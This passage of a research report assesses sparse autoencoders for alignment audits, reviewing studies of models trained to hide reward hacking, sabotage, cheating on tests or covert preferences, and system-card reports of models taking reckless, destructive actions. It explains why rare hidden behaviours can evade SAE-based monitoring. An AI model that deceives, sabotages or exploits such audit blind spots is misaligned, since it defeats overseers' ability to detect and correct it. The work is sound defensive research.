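| Detection of rare, labeled concepts | The best neuron does about as well as a classifier on the whole layer | The classifier does much better, for more independent concepts than the layer has dimensions |
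| Response to small disturbances | No special treatment of directions between neurons | Stronger correction of errors along some of those directions |

The left-hand predictions apply to MLP layers, because the residual stream has no neurons. No single measurement is conclusive. For example, a classifier can beat the best neuron when features are merely rotated away from the neurons' axes, so the number of independent concepts also matters. The labels have to come from outside the SAE and cover concepts too rare to affect the average loss.

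A good first test would be to count stable latents in GPT-2. One could train SAEs from several random starts on the 3,072 neurons of an MLP layer and on the residual stream beside it, and repeat both on a random network at several values of L0. If Linsefors is right, the residual stream should again have many more stable latents than dimensions, while the MLP layer should have at most about two per neuron, close to the neurons' axes. Thousands more stable latents in the MLP layer would be strong evidence against her view and Cammarata's if they were absent from the random network and not explained by curves.

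## Using the prediction when auditing a frontier model

Before releasing a model, AI companies conduct an alignment audit to check it for harmful or hidden tendencies that they did not intend to create. An auditor with access to the model's activations can train an SAE on them and look for latents linked to deception or sabotage. The auditor then has to decide how much finding such a latent proves, and how reassuring it is to find none.

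### Audits of models with planted behaviors

Researchers can measure how well audits work by planting a behavior in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores by unintended means, known as reward hacking, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams detected the objective. The teams had several tools, so the result does not show how much SAEs contributed. A team also can't repeat the test with the same planted behavior, because it then knows the answer.

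*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat the game as often as needed. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Half of the models learned their behavior from documents describing it and half from example conversations. All then received either weaker or stronger training not to confess. In each run, the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and submitted ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. Each tool was tested in 16 runs per model.

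The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which uses no activations. In this tool, a second model writes many openings, and the audited model continues them as plain text instead of as a chat. SAEs helped little for any type of model.

The five tools that use a model's internals, including SAEs, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the same tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues found that noisy evidence can lead the agent away from questions that would have worked.

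SAEs did help in one case. One model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE had latents for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. A difference this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such comparisons, but this is one example from 56 models, and Sheshadri and colleagues had also used this model to develop their tools. Three other tools did better on it, with 14 or 15 successes.

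In another case, the agent failed to use relevant evidence from the SAE. The model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. Latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems were active, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of testing for this kind of cheating. A more capable agent might have made the connection. However, Barez and colleagues also report that current tools for reading a model's internals do not clearly help AI agents that investigate other models.

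The SAE tool had two handicaps. It used activations from only 50 general prompts, which might not trigger a behavior limited to particular situations. Also, the company Goodfire had trained the SAE on the original Llama model, so it could not have learned any new directions created by planting the behavior. *AuditBench* therefore tests a ready-made SAE, and one trained on the altered model might do better.

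Audits can also succeed without SAEs. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an Anthropic agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviors. But Sheshadri and colleagues cite a game in which auditors who could not see inside the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed on tests. Such failures are a reason to keep looking for useful internal evidence.

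Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the methods Anthropic uses to audit its models before release. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag two harmless ones. Because there were only three saboteurs, this result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 63% at the 95% confidence level. The researchers also had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

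Planted behaviors may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning (further training on one specific behavior) changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results can depend strongly on how researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether a tool's benefit carries over to natural behaviors.

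### SAEs compared with simpler methods

An auditor who already has labeled examples of a behavior can train a linear probe on them instead of using an SAE. The auditor can also train the same kind of classifier on SAE latents, which might make the behavior easier to learn.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and others at Google DeepMind reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks in a progress update (cited in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*) and gave SAE research a lower priority. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 datasets. In every setting they examined, classifiers trained on SAE latents did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression. The latents did better on some datasets, but adding them to the simpler methods brought no consistent improvement.

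Other researchers have reported better results for SAEs, partly because they used different baselines. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) compares several of these studies. In one, the SAE classifier could combine latents from many tokens, while the baseline used only the last token's activations. When Kantamneni and colleagues also let an ordinary probe combine information across tokens, the SAE's apparent advantage shrank. According to the survey, baselines do not explain all the differences between the studies, which also used different models, latents and classifiers.

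Better SAEs have not yet changed this conclusion. The design introduced in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beat earlier designs on a common SAE benchmark, but only marginally on the 113 datasets.

The evidence on steering, or changing a model's behavior through a latent, is more favorable to SAEs. They had done worse than simple methods on AxBench, a 2025 steering benchmark, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute that SAEs are bad at steering. They found that SAEs with well-chosen and well-labeled latents performed about as well as LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. Some of the earlier failures may have come from choosing the wrong latents, not from the dictionary itself.

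This is encouraging for auditors who want to test a latent's effect, but it does not overturn the negative results on detection. In Bal's toy models, some latents could steer a feature but never fired for it, so auditors could not use them to detect it.

Bal also searched a published SAE for GPT-2 Small for matches to 83 concepts. Only seven had a matching latent, and one of the seven never fired for its concept. A few latents were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. If the SAE should have had a latent for each concept, it missed at least 92% of them, although some of Bal's concept directions may have been inaccurate.

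The results on probes apply to properties the auditor has labels for. They are a reason to prefer a probe when monitoring a known behavior, but a probe can't search for a behavior that nobody has thought of. SAEs could still be useful for that search, though *AuditBench* tested this use too and found that prompting worked better.

### SAEs in recent system cards

Developers publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a model before releasing it. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It also covers features for "transgressive action" in cases where the model acted too aggressively.

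Third-party notes on the card give more detail. *White-Box Interpretability* describes an SAE trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, using a snapshot of the model taken late in training. Anthropic used gradients to estimate which latents would most affect the output if changed slightly. The labels on these latents included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". *Section 4b* describes an automated system that selected latents for reward hacking, deception, distress and awareness of being tested, and regularly sampled training transcripts.

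Training transcripts are more useful to an SAE here than *AuditBench*'s 50 prompts because they show how the model behaves when it can gain from cheating. An SAE based on a snapshot of the model could still miss a feature that forms later in training.

In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. The actions were visible without the internal evidence, which helped explain them.

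In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low". It raised the rating because it was more uncertain after incidents involving model behavior in cybersecurity tests.

The latest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, appeared on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. The contents of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) show that their system card again has a section on the model's internals, along with an automated behavioral audit and a test of whether the model protects its goals from training. A section on internals might not involve SAEs, since probes and steering vectors also use a model's internals.

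### Why a missing latent is weak evidence

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous feature. The audit finds the feature in 20% of the models that have it and wrongly reports it in 1% of those that don't. The chance that the model has the feature is then:

| Result | Chance that the model has the feature |
|---|---|
| Before the audit | 10% |
| The audit reports the feature | 69% |
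| The audit does not report it | 8% |

For a negative result to lower the chance that a model has the feature to 1%, the audit would have to find the feature in about 91% of the models that have it. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why an audit with a high miss rate can provide strong evidence that a feature is present and almost no evidence that it is absent.

The false alarm rate also matters. If the audit also reported the feature in 20% of the models without it, a positive result would leave the chance that the model has the feature at 10%. Requiring an interpretable label does not by itself keep false alarms low, because SAEs with nearly random directions can also get good interpretability scores. Causal tests are better evidence. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by strength, and reserve the strongest claims for cases where researchers change the feature and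 measure the effect on the network's behavior.

Even a latent that passes such a test needs careful interpretation. A model that can summarize a crime novel probably has features for deception, whether or not it deceives its users. A latent is evidence of dangerous behavior only if it fires while the model itself is acting deceptively and the behavior changes when the auditor changes the latent.

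A latent for a feature can be missing for many reasons. The layer may not store the feature, in which case the SAE's result is correct for that layer, though another layer may still contain it. Small dictionaries tend to recover common features first, and a rare feature may have too few training examples. A more specific latent may have absorbed part of the feature's role, or the auditor's prompts may never trigger the feature.

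*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) gives an example of information that no single latent captured in a model that analyzes signals from particle detectors. A linear probe could predict errors in the model's direction estimates with an AUROC of 0.925, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one 92.5% of the time. None of the SAE's latents passed the tests for this property, so an auditor who looked only at single latents would have wrongly concluded that the information was absent.

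### A feature that fires once per million tokens

A dangerous behavior may be extremely rare in ordinary text. Suppose its feature fires on one token in a million. Sarkar and Deka trained their SAEs for Pythia-410M on 300 million tokens, which would contain about

300,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 300

occurrences of the feature. However, they counted a latent as live only if it fired on more than one token in 100,000, or 3,000 times in a sample of that size. Even a latent that detected every occurrence would fall short by a factor of ten, and an auditor who examined only live latents would never see it.

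More text of the same kind would not help. Three billion tokens would contain about 3,000 occurrences, but the cutoff would rise to 30,000. The auditor would have to lower the cutoff or use text in which the feature is more common.

The SAE may not learn such a feature. If the feature's strength is 1 when active, a latent that reconstructs it perfectly lowers the average squared error by at most 0.000001. Suppose another feature of the same strength fires on one token in 1,000, and the SAE can reconstruct it 1% better by splitting its latent in two. Splitting lowers the average error by 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, ten times as much. An SAE that minimizes its error would therefore use a spare latent to split the common feature rather than to learn the rare one.

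The feature count gives a rough idea of how large a dictionary would need to be. Suppose a layer has 100 million features, with 100 active at once, and that a feature's firing probability is proportional to 1/i, where i is its rank from most to least common. The probabilities have to add up to 100, so each feature's probability is about 5.3/i. A feature that fires once per million tokens would then rank about 5.3 millionth. If an SAE recovered features strictly in order of prevalence, it would need more than five million latents to recover this feature. With 131,072 latents, it would recover only features that fire at least once every 25,000 tokens.

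The 1/i distribution is an assumption: it comes from token frequencies, and nobody knows whether features follow it. SAEs also don't recover features strictly in order of frequency. But the calculation shows that even a dictionary that is large by current standards can have little chance of containing a latent for a very rare behavior.

Changing the training text could help more than enlarging the dictionary. Suppose the feature fires on one token in 100 in transcripts of the behavior. If such transcripts made up 1% of the training text, the feature would fire on one token in 10,000 overall, 100 times as often as before. For an SAE trained on 300 million tokens, 1% is three million tokens. The expected benefit follows from the prevalence order of Peng and colleagues, though they did not test it on hidden behaviors. The auditor would also need to know what kind of text to add.

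### A procedure for auditors

The following procedure measures how often a dictionary misses features like the one in question. Researchers have tested some steps separately, but the procedure as a whole is inferred from their results.

1. **Name the feature and estimate how often it fires.** "Deception" is too broad. "Hiding a known error from the user" is specific enough to label in transcripts, which then give an estimate of the rate. If nobody has observed the behavior, the auditor can use a range, such as one token in 100,000 to one in ten million. The weather labels for cyclones show that a rate can come from outside the SAE, but doing the same for a hidden behavior is untested.

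2. **Estimate k and n over a range of L0.** The auditor should train SAEs with several values of L0 and several dictionary sizes, because a single SAE mostly reflects its settings. With k between 100 and 500 and n between one million and 100 million, k ln(n/k) lies between about 900 and 6,100. A layer of width 10,000 would probably have room for all the features, although the formula's unknown constant makes this uncertain at the upper end. The same range limits what the dictionary can contain. With 131,072 latents, at most 13% of a million features could have their own latent, and at most 0.13% of 100 million. Ways of finding k have worked on synthetic data, but estimates of n for real networks remain unreliable.

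3. **Plant controls of similar rarity.** A colleague can train the model to show several harmless behaviors, each with a trigger about as rare as the feature in question, and not tell the auditor what they are. The SAE should then be trained on the altered model. Rare facts or names that the model already knows can serve as additional controls, since a text search shows where they occur. Researchers have tested planted behaviors many times, but matching the controls to the feature's rarity is an inference from the order in which SAEs recover features.

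4. **Compare the latents with a linear probe.** If a probe detects a control and no latent does, the information is in the activations and the SAE missed it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also tests classifiers that use 20 randomly chosen active latents, a useful check on whether the selected latents are better than arbitrary ones. Comparisons with probes are well tested. For rare features, the auditor should also count false alarms. If a feature fires once per million tokens, a detector that wrongly fires on 0.1% of the other tokens produces about 1,000 false alarms for each real occurrence.

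5. **Repeat with different random starts.** A latent that appears in only one of several SAEs needs more evidence than one that appears in all of them. Researchers have tested this on GPT-2 and smaller models, though agreement alone is not proof.

6. **Change the latent and measure the effect.** The auditor should strengthen and weaken it, and compare the effect with that of a latent that fires about as often. It is also important to check that the latent fires when the feature is present. Studies of toy models, forecasters and weather models have used tests of this kind, though few combined all of these checks.

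7. **Report the miss rate.** This is the share of controls for which no latent passed the tests, and the auditor should fix the passing standard in advance. Finding all of 20 controls still allows a true miss rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence. Getting that limit down to 5% takes 59 controls with no misses. If planted behaviors are easier to find than natural ones, the true miss rate will be higher still. Using the rate on controls to judge a negative result is an inference that nobody can check directly for unknown behaviors.

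The results support different conclusions:

| Result | What the auditor may conclude |
|---|---|
| A latent has a worrying label, but nobody has tested its effect | There is a hypothesis to investigate |
| A latent fires during the behavior, and changing it changes the behavior | The model has an internal direction that contributes to the behavior |
| A probe detects the property, but no latent does | The information is present and the dictionary missed it |
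| No latent appears, and the SAE missed most of the controls | Almost nothing about whether the feature is present |
| No latent appears, and the SAE found nearly all the controls | The feature is less likely to be present in that layer, if it resembles the controls |

### Should auditors rely on dictionaries?

The best argument for relying on dictionaries is that auditors can use them without knowing what to look for. A probe needs labeled examples of each behavior, while a single SAE can provide thousands of possibilities to investigate. Once auditors have tested a latent, they can monitor it with little compute across many transcripts, including those from training. Supporters can also argue that current results understate what SAEs could do. Jørgensen and Hansen improved steering by choosing latents more carefully, and Peng and colleagues expect larger SAEs with suitable sparsity to recover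 more features and recover them more consistently.

One argument for using dictionaries only to suggest hypotheses is that probes usually detect known properties at least as well, and in *AuditBench* the best prompting tools were much better at finding unknown behaviors. Larger dictionaries may narrow the gap, but the rarest behaviors are the hardest for them to capture and may also be the most dangerous. A model that behaves badly in one situation out of a million could pass an audit because its SAE never learned the relevant feature.

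The choice depends mainly on the miss rate for features as rare as the ones that matter, and no published result shows that this rate is low. **For now, auditors should use SAEs to suggest hypotheses and should not treat a missing latent as evidence that a model is safe.** Testing hypotheses this way can be worthwhile even if most are wrong, because each test often takes only a few more prompts. With the model that opposed AI regulation, the latents suggested a topic, and ordinary questions then revealed the behavior.
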